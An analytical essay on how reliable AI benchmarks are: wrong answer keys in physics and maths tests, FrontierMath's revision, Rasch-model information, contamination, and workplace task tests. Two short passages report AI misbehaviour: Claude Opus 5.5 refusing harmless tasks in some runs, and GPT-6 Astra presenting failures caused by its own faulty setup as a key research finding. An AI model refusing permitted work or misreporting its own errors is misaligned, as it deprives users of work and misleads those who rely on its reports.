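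| Benchmark | Cases | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 308 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases were model errors, but the total combines two kinds of audit. For the first four benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. It had up to five attempts on the first two benchmarks and one on the other two. Only 12 of the 250 failures, about 5%, were model errors.

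For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists instead reviewed every question they could cover, regardless of the model's answer. The 51 benchmark errors they found are therefore defective problems, some of which the model may have answered correctly. The error rates are still high, at 21 of 56 challenges in CritPt and 30 of 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark. Physicists wrote both sets with great care, so expert authorship and long revision evidently don't guarantee valid problems.

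The genuine model errors are often oversights. One question asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves.

### A missing convention

Many of the defects are subtler than a wrong sign. CritPt's challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which a quantum spin sits at each corner of a honeycomb grid and interacts with its three neighbours. At each corner, one bond couples the x components of the spins, another the y components and the third the z components, with strengths J_x, J_y and J_z. The task is to find, for a small grid with all three strengths set to 1, how many states share the lowest energy, how many of those belong to a class called the flux-free sector, and what that energy is to three decimal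 places.

The statement doesn't include the formula for the energy. Physicists write spins in two common ways, as Pauli matrices σ, whose possible values are +1 and −1, or as spin operators S = σ/2, whose values are +1/2 and −1/2. For two neighbouring spins i and j,

S_i S_j = (σ_i / 2)(σ_j / 2) = σ_i σ_j / 4

Every term in the total energy contains one such product, so switching from Pauli matrices to spin operators divides the whole energy by four. A lowest energy of −10, for example, would become −2.5. The two counts don't change, because the same states still have the lowest energy. A solver who chose the unintended convention could therefore get all the physics right, answer two of the three parts correctly, and still fail the challenge.

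The auditor repaired the item by adding the formula

H = −Σ σ_i^x σ_j^x − Σ σ_i^y σ_j^y − Σ σ_i^z σ_j^z

where each sum runs over one kind of bond. The calculation is as hard as before, but now it has one answer.

Whether the original problem was defective is a matter of judgment. Alexei Kitaev's 2006 paper on the model used Pauli matrices, so a specialist could argue that the convention was standard. The auditor thought both conventions were common enough to leave a careful solver unsure which was meant. An audit's error rate depends on many such judgments about how much background a solver should have.

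Repairing the problem statements also affected CritPt's scores less than one would expect from the number of repairs. Under the auditors' grading, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged only about five points lower on the original statements than on the repaired ones, presumably because it usually guessed the intended meaning.

### The FrontierMath revision

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians had reviewed every problem in the new benchmark. Second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate they compared with that of the image dataset ImageNet. They promised more expert review and larger bounties for error reports.

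The true rate was about eight times higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. The second version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's changelog, it corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

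Bad luck in the subsample probably doesn't explain the early estimate. If the true error rate was 42%, a reviewer who caught every error would expect to find about eight flawed problems in a sample of 20. More likely, the second reviewers followed the written solutions and missed the same mistakes as the authors. Tier 4 problems were also harder to repair, and Epoch AI removed 14% of them, compared with under 2% in the lower tiers.

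*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the benchmark's first public sample problem, on a conjecture by Emil Artin about prime numbers, made no sense as stated. Although the problem was public, apparently nobody had told Epoch AI. The problem's author agreed in the comments that one formula was nonsense and had it fixed.

Epoch AI found that the models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher. GPT-5.5's scores indicate the size of the change, though they come from different sources. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 35.4% on the original Tier 4 (17 of 48 private problems), and The Decoder reports Epoch AI's result on the new version as about 75% (some 31 of 41).

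The corrections can explain most of that rise, but probably not all of it. Removing seven problems, none of them among the 17 the model had solved, would raise the score only to 17/41, or 41%. If the model also went from failing all 12 corrected problems to solving all of them, it would reach 29/41, or 71%. The last few points would have to come from different settings or from chance.

### How far to trust the audits

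An auditor who reads only a model's failures will find the defects that lowered its score but miss those that raised it. Ansari and colleagues' first four audits have this limitation, since nobody checked whether GPT-5.6-Sol had matched a wrong key on some of the 252 questions it had passed. A model can match a wrong key by guessing among options or by making the same mistake as the question's author.

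The scores from Zhai and colleagues, whose experts looked at every item, give a rough upper limit on this undeserved credit. Before the corrections, models were marked right on 8% to 20% of the items that were later revised. Those items make up about a quarter of the text questions, so the credit was worth two to five points of the total score. Some of it was deserved, since fixing a formatting error doesn't change the answer. The same models gained 30 to 40 points on these items after revision, so wrong keys seem to lower scores far more than they raise them.

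The physics audit also slightly undercounts the model's errors. If an item was defective, the reviewers recorded a benchmark error rather than a model error, even if the model's answer was also wrong.

A bigger problem is that before-and-after scores often cover different questions. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the second figure leaves out the 86 defective questions. The model had failed all of them in the audit run, so leaving them out was bound to raise its score. If it solved half of the 86 after they were repaired, it would score about 66% on all 202 questions. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly but was marked wrong because the answer key was wrong, which suggests a score nearer the top of the possible range.

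CMT-Benchmark offers the cleanest comparison because the auditors dropped only one problem and used the same grader before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. But a repair that states a missing assumption may also give the solver a hint, even though the auditors tried not to make the physics easier.

Auditors can also be wrong. Two physicists independently labelled 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of these, they disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made an error. If all 22 were model errors, the number of model errors would rise from 12 to at most 34, or 14% of the 250. The main conclusion would still hold, but the reviewers had all seen an AI-generated preliminary review, which could have led them to make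 the same mistakes.

One correction by Zhai and colleagues shows how an audit can replace one debatable answer with another. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, and a larger "target" model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), where each P is the probability that model gives the piece. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate in a test where the same model plays both roles. The original answer was below 1, because the hardware performs the two models' calculations in different ways and the results differ slightly. The corrected answer is exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal in theory. An engineer running the test might well see a rate below 1. The item seems ambiguous, and its author may have wanted to test whether the reader knew about these small numerical differences.

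Anthropic independently had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the corrected version. The company benefits from high scores, and it used a different grader and different repairs. Still, it is reassuring that a separate group of experts also found many of the statements defective.

Auditors can't fully check some benchmarks because not all the answers are public. PHYBench has 500 questions, but only 100 have public answers. Ansari and colleagues requested the rest and didn't receive them.

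### How to check a key

The most valuable check is for another expert to solve the problem without seeing the key. CMT-Benchmark's reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, and CritPt's reviewers had no official solution to read. Following a plausible argument is much easier than noticing what it leaves out, as FrontierMath's first reviewers probably found. The solver should also quickly check things such as the key's sign, its units and a simple special case. In PHYBench, one key for the minimum speed of a moving medium was a long expression that simplifies to zero, whatever the numbers in the problem.

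A second expert should then solve the problem independently of the first. Two physicists agreed on only 71% of the labels in the audit, so one person's verdict on a hard item isn't enough. Each problem in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark had only one reviewer. If the two solutions differ, a third person can decide whether someone made a mistake or the problem statement allows both answers.

Checking a large test this way is expensive, but experts can start with the items where a model's answer differs from the key. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a model that solves 95% of the sound items gives a different answer from the key on about 98 items, and about half of those keys are wrong. Keeping only these items ruins a filtered test, but reviewing them is an efficient way to find errors. If two experts each spent two hours on an item at GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, checking the 98 items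 would cost about $39,000, compared with $400,000 for all 1,000.

People should review each flagged question and decide whether it is faulty. Zhai and colleagues treat a question that several strong models fail as a candidate for review, but they don't accept agreement among models as proof that a key is right. Models' stated confidence in their answers is a weaker signal, since it rose by only 2 to 11 points on average when Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty statements. Experts should also check a random sample of the items on which models and key agree, because models can receive undeserved credit only on those items.

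If the builder filters out items that models solve, checking the answer keys after the filter takes less work than checking them before. Suppose a check before filtering corrects nine-tenths of the 50 wrong keys, leaving five. A filter model that solves 95% of the sound items would leave about 50 of them, so the five wrong keys would still make up 9% of the test. Checking after the filter would take a tenth of the work and leave no more wrong keys. The builder should then run the filter models again on each corrected item, since a model may have already given the correct answer and been marked wrong.

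Errors will remain, so a benchmark needs a way to correct them in public. Epoch AI gave its corrected FrontierMath a new version number, listed how many problems it had changed, and kept the first version available. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain items with a note on the source of each doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Anyone who reports a score should name the version, because the same model can score 35% on one version of FrontierMath Tier 4 and 75% on another.

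## What a score below half shows

Sawada and colleagues reported in the abstract of the ARB paper that the models of 2023 scored "well below 50% on more demanding tasks". Builders of later tests cited similar, and often much lower, scores as a reason to use their tests. They rarely explained why a low score makes a test worth using, but the argument seems to need five premises.

1. A low score leaves room to improve.
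2. Scores near the middle of the range separate models best.
3. The number is easy to read, since a model that scores 50% has solved half the problems.
4. Contamination can't have helped much, or the score would be higher.
5. The missing marks reveal an ability that the models lack.

Most of these claims hold after some correction. Readers care most about the claim that a model lacks an ability, but a score alone can't establish it.

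### Room to improve

A model that scores 35% has 65 points left to gain only if a perfect solver would score 100%. Wrong answer keys lower that maximum. GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems (35%) in the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Epoch AI later corrected 12 of the 48 and removed seven. If the old keys rejected every right answer to those 19 problems, a perfect solver would have scored 29/48, or 60%, and GPT-5.5 would have had 25 points left to gain.

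An audit's defect rate gives only a rough idea of the maximum achievable score, because a good solver can often guess what an ambiguous problem means. GPT-5.6-Sol apparently did this when Ansari and colleagues tested it on CritPt's original wording.

Some benchmark builders know from the start that nobody can score 100%. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of 50 unsolved problems whose solution would be a concrete object, such as a graph, that a program can check. Epoch AI estimates that no such object exists for 10–40% of the problems, which puts the maximum score between 60% and 90%.

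Part of the remaining room for improvement reflects inconsistency rather than missing skill. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Ansari and colleagues kept, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. More than half of the missing 21 points therefore came from questions it solved on some attempts and failed on others.

### Separating models

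The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for school and psychological tests, explains why middling scores are useful. It places each test-taker's ability θ and each item's difficulty b on one scale. The probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the curve behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with the steepness fixed at 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%.

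If a model has probability p of answering an item correctly, a small increase in its ability raises its expected score on that item by p(1 − p) times the increase. The variance of the score on a single answer is also p(1 − p). An item's information is the square of the expected score's rate of increase with ability, divided by this variance, which again gives p(1 − p). Information peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. With n items of equal difficulty, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(np(1 − p)).

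The table shows what this means for a test with 200 such items.

| Score | Score with one more unit of ability | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.7 points | 0.71 units |
| 5% | 13% | 1.5 points | 0.32 units |
| 20% | 40% | 2.8 points | 0.18 units |
| 50% | 73% | 3.5 points | 0.14 units |
| 80% | 92% | 2.8 points | 0.18 units |
| 95% | 98% | 1.5 points | 0.32 units |
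| 99% | 99.6% | 0.7 points | 0.71 units |

On a 200-item benchmark, one more unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, a gain of more than six standard errors, but from 95% to only 98%, a gain of two. A builder would need about 1,050 items at 95% to measure ability as precisely as 200 items at 50%.

The table is symmetrical, so the argument against a saturated test also applies to one that nearly every model fails. A score of 5% measures a model's ability no more precisely than a score of 95% does. The premise supports scores between roughly 20% and 80%, whether above or below half.

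A large test can make up for low information per question. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, so o1's score of 8% gave a total information of 2,500 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 184. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so its total can't exceed 50 at any score.

An average score near 50% doesn't guarantee much information either. Suppose a model has a 98% chance on each of 100 easy items and a 2% chance on each of 100 hard ones. Its expected score is 50%, but the total information is only 3.9, the same as if it had a 98% chance on every item. Real exams contain many items of both kinds. Stanford's AIMS lab has published item-by-item results for 19 AI systems on the exam that Phan and colleagues built. Of six sample questions that span the range of difficulty, three had a success rate of 0%, and the others had rates of 44%, 78% and 100%. A question that every system fails or every system solves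 can't be used to distinguish between them.

The most informative score is higher for multiple-choice items than for open ones. If a model solves a four-option item with probability p and otherwise guesses at random, its chance of a right answer is 0.25 + 0.75p, and the item is most informative at a score of about 68%. At 50%, it provides 0.11 units of information, less than half of what an open item provides at the same score.

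Defects lower models' scores and obscure the differences between them. On the original CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points (32.3% to 17.7%). On the repaired challenges that Ansari and colleagues kept, it led by 33 points (87.5% to 54.6%). The two comparisons use different sets of challenges and different graders, so the repairs may not account for the whole increase in the lead.

### What half means

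The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks blindly among m options. If its score is s, the share it knows is

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For a score of 50% on four-option questions, k is 0.25/0.75, or 33%. For example, a model could know the answers to 100 of 300 questions and guess on the other 200. It would get 50 of those right by luck, for a total of 150 right answers.

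The correction is too small if the model can rule out some of the options before it guesses.

Luck adds little to scores on open-answer questions, but the average can still mislead by hiding large differences between parts of a test. A model that solves 80% of the items in one part and 5% in the other scores 50% overall if the first part contains three-fifths of the items. The ARB abstract avoids this problem by limiting its claim to the more demanding tasks. An average over all of ARB could have been above half, because law and the MCAT supply most of the items.

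An average of 50% can also come from two different patterns across repeated attempts. One model might solve each problem on half of its attempts, while another always solves the same half of the problems. Over four attempts, the first would solve about 94% of the problems at least once, and the second only 50%. On the original physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47.3% and solved 55.9% at least once, so it behaved much more like the second. A single run can't distinguish the two cases, which call for different remedies. The first model might improve a lot by checking its work.

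The halfway mark does not correspond to any human standard either. Expert teams at Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition solved 19% of the problems on average, while the experts who answered GPQA's questions scored 65%. A model that scored 40% on both would be 21 points above the FrontierMath teams and 25 points below the GPQA experts.

### How much contamination can explain

If a model scores 8%, memorised answers can account for at most eight percentage points. That does not limit what proportion of the score came from memorisation, which is what readers usually care about.

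Suppose a model has memorised a share q of the answer keys and solves a share a of the other items by its own work. Its score is

s = q + (1 − q)a

so a = (s − q)/(1 − q). With a fifth of the keys memorised, a score of 90% implies that the model solves 87.5% of the other items, and memorisation has added 2.5 points. A score of 40% implies that it solves only 25%, and memorisation has added 15. The same leak therefore inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's, because the strong model would have solved most of the leaked items anyway.

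Small leaks of benchmark questions into training data also matter more when all scores are low. If one model scores 8% on 2,500 questions and another scores 3%, 125 memorised answers could account for the entire gap. GPT-4 scored far below half on ARB's symbolic physics items, and it may have memorised many of the answers it got right, since the reasoning behind most of them was faulty.

Wrong answer keys can help detect a leak. The key for the four-star problem gives −√2 for a ratio that must be positive. A model that gave the same answer would probably have seen the key, since a solver without it would be unlikely to arrive at that value. Once an audit has identified plainly wrong keys, builders can check which models match them more often than chance and shared mistakes would explain.

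### Whether an ability is missing

Solving a new problem with sound reasoning shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't. The answer key may be wrong or the grader too strict. The model may also have lacked a calculator, spent too little effort or put the answer in the wrong place.

These explanations can account for much of a low score. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on Humanity's First Exam at several levels of reasoning effort. On their strictest measure, which requires repeated success, the model scored 8.0% at the minimal setting, where it wrote no reasoning, and 44.7% at the high setting. Anyone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model couldn't do elementary tasks reliably.

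Some missing marks have nothing to do with reasoning. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless tasks in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its score on the strict measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. In the AIMS lab's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking has an accuracy of 24% on Humanity's Last Exam, while a closely related version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, has exactly 0%. Researchers recorded only 39% of the possible results in that dataset, so the 0% is more likely due to a small number of attempts or a fault in collecting the answers than to a complete lack of ability.

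Samuel Bowman called the general mistake "underclaiming", which means understating what current systems can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which Sawada and colleagues cite when they warn against pathological test problems, he argued that researchers trying to counter hype had often described failures more broadly than their evidence allowed. One of his main examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages and found that the systems of the day did much worse. Later papers kept citing the result as a fact about language systems in general, after newer models had replaced the ones they had tested.

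Bowman thought that understating what these systems can do was harmful even when the motive was caution. Researchers who are wrong about what the systems can't do lose credibility when they warn about real faults, and a public that believes the technology is weak will prepare badly for stronger versions.

Low scores can still be evidence about ability, but somebody has to rule out the other explanations, as Sawada and colleagues partly did for GPT-4. They read its solutions and found a logical error or an invented fact in 88% of the responses on numerical mathematics items. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-4 couldn't reliably carry out long derivations when it worked alone with the prompts of 2023. This conclusion applies only to that model under those conditions. The phrase "current models" in the paper's abstract was accurate in July 2023 but soon went out of date.

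### How long low scores lasted

The best models initially scored below half on four later benchmarks, and far below half on three of them. The table compares an early score on each benchmark with a recent one.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4, 39% (November 2023) | GPT-5, 84.5% (August 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | o1, 8.0% (early 2025) | Claude Fable 5 with tools, 64.5% (June 2026) |
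| FrontierMath | Best models, under 2% (late 2024) | GPT-6 Astra, 98% on the corrected Tier 4 (September 2026) |
| CritPt | GPT-5 with code, 10.6% (2025) | GPT-5.6-Sol, 87.5% on repaired challenges (2026) |

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond and found a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5. It compared its own results for eight leading models with the scores their developers had published (or, in one case, endorsed) and found no significant difference for any of them. The rise in scores on this test therefore doesn't come from developers reporting flattering numbers, although Epoch AI's check can't detect contamination.

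The FrontierMath figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model's release. If the figure refers to the 41 private problems, the model missed one. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark, and the early score covered the whole set, so the comparison understates the progress, if anything. However, corrections to the problems raised every model's score, which makes the progress look larger.

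The CritPt result depends heavily on who does the grading. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on the official system but solved seven-eighths of the repaired challenges. From the official score alone, a reader would have concluded that research-level physics was mostly out of the model's reach.

The Rasch scale gives a rough idea of how fast scores rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose from 8.0% to 64.5%, a gain of about three units, in about 17 months. On GPQA Diamond, after correction for guessing, they rose from 19% to 79%, or 2.8 units, in 21 months. A test separates models well when scores are between 20% and 80%, a range of about 2.8 units, so at those rates scores would stay in that range for about 15 to 21 months. This is a crude estimate from two tests, and Fable 5 had tools that the earlier score didn't allow for, but it agrees with how quickly builders have had to replace their exams.

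In all four cases, the low score showed that models had room to improve, but not how soon they would improve. Models approached saturation within about two years of a 2% score in one case and a 39% score in another.

### An exam without an answer key

A newer mathematics benchmark avoids several of these problems by using questions that nobody has answered. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 conjectures, open as of August 2026, that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had criticised the use of the whole list as a benchmark because many of the problems were obscure and easy. For this benchmark, he chose the problems that looked hardest and most interesting from 652 open ones. Each had to be difficult and interesting enough that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

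Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation, so there is no reference answer that could be wrong. A program called Comparator, which runs in a separate environment that the model can't alter, checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement, uses only Lean's standard axioms and passes Lean's own checker. Translating a conjecture into Lean could still introduce a mistake, so Bloom reviewed the automated translations.

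Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no network access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol) solved none.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the open conjectures in the same season that OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. On the Rasch scale, the two results would put the conjectures about seven units above the Tier 4 problems. Neither test can compare the best models well, because they solve nearly all of one and almost none of the other. A model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%, so the open-conjecture test can't rank the four models that scored zero.

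However, the 3% score is valuable regardless of ranking, because each success is a new theorem. No mathematician had solved any of these problems, some of which had been open for decades, so the human score was zero by construction.

GPT-6 Astra also resolved a conjecture from 1931, but it spent too much to earn credit. The conjecture concerns sets of n whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of two have this property, and for n = 4 they give {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has the property, and its largest member is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member, N, can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction ε, however small, there are such sets with N ≤ ε2ⁿ.

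GPT-6 Astra found one disproof during the benchmark run that the score leaves out, because it cost $405 and the limit was $300. Across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, including ones with larger budgets, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Resolved in | Cost of each resolution |
|---|---|---|
| #74, on nearly two-colourable graphs | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| #126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
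| #1, on distinct sums | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548, on trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| #571, on the number of edges in graphs | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Another 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending eleven times as much raised the number of problems solved from two to five, so the 3% score depends partly on the budget.

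Using open problems also avoids most concerns about memorisation, because no full solution existed for a model to memorise. A conjecture loses this protection once someone solves it, and Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping problems resolved before a model's training cutoff.

A score below half still doesn't show that a model can't do the mathematics. The model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that Lean's library doesn't contain. It also gets no credit for proving that a conjecture would resolve another famous open problem, though mathematicians might accept that as a final answer. A conjecture could also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

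Builders who want scores in the informative range could use problems harder than exam questions but easier than famous conjectures. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians encountered in their own research and solved but never published. In its second round, expert referees judged proofs from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. However, the grading required thirty referees to read 39 submissions, and referees would have to grade a new set of proofs for each new system.

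### What exam scores predict

People mostly use exam scores to predict how a model will perform elsewhere. They want to know, among other things, whether it will get an easy task right every time, but a single attempt at a set of hard problems can't show that.

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure this. Its 544 problems form 136 families, each with an original problem and three close variants. One problem asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Every model attempted each problem six times, and the researchers used those runs to estimate single-try accuracy, which is the usual average, and a stricter measure. The strict measure is the share of families in which a model would get all four problems right on four attempts each, or 16 successes in a row.

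| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try and by 29 points on the strict measure, which requires success on all 16 attempts. Some drop from the single-try score is inevitable. If failures were random, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% would become 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, and Opus 5.5's 91.2% would become 23%. The actual figures are much higher because each model's failures cluster on particular problems, which it gets wrong on most or all attempts.

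However, models handle close variants almost as if they were unrelated problems. When one of the 12 best models failed any problem in a family of four, it usually failed only one and solved the other three on all six attempts. Most of the failures are therefore probably not due to a missing ability. A user who has seen a model count the mugs in one picture also can't safely assume it will count them in the next.

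Human difficulty is a poor guide to where these failures occur. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. They did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. Across 19 kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

Kelly and colleagues kept only original problems and variants that at least one model in a panel had failed, so their results exaggerate how often models fail on easy requests in general. The panel models were older than those in the table, which makes the comparison between the newer ones fairer. That comparison shows that leading on harder tests doesn't guarantee consistency. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in November 2026, as Hong notes, yet Fable 5.2 came ninth of 18 models on the strict measure.

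People also want to know whether a model can do their work. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's jobs. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design. Each model received roughly the background that a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

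Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. Epoch AI's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The models failed even though the score was above half, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

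A model that scores 65% with partial credit may still rarely complete a whole task. If a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would still succeed only 60% of the time. In practice, requirements aren't independent and some matter more than others, but a task is complete only when every important requirement is met.

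The models also made mistakes that exam questions rarely test for. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The task required GPT-6 Astra to notice that its own setup was wrong, which a physics exam doesn't require because its problems are fixed and have definite answers. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

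The test is small, and its graders came from a single organisation that was judging its own work. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Leaving out tasks that models can do lowers the average score, just as filtering questions does on an exam.

Even among exams, a model that leads in one subject may not lead in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

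The Remote Labor Index gives a second comparison, using real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and web applications. People judge whether an AI agent's work on each project is at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Two of the models in that update also have scores on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4.

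| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 16.1% |

The model that did better in mathematics also did better on the freelance projects, which fits the general factor in benchmark scores. But no one could have predicted from a model's 88% in mathematics that it would complete about one freelance project in six. Exam scores seem to help somewhat in predicting which model will do better at other work, but very little in predicting how well it will do.

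Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the freelance test and two other tests of digital work and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but a model that scored high on them might still be unable to do a whole job, in which people often have to work out for themselves what the task is.
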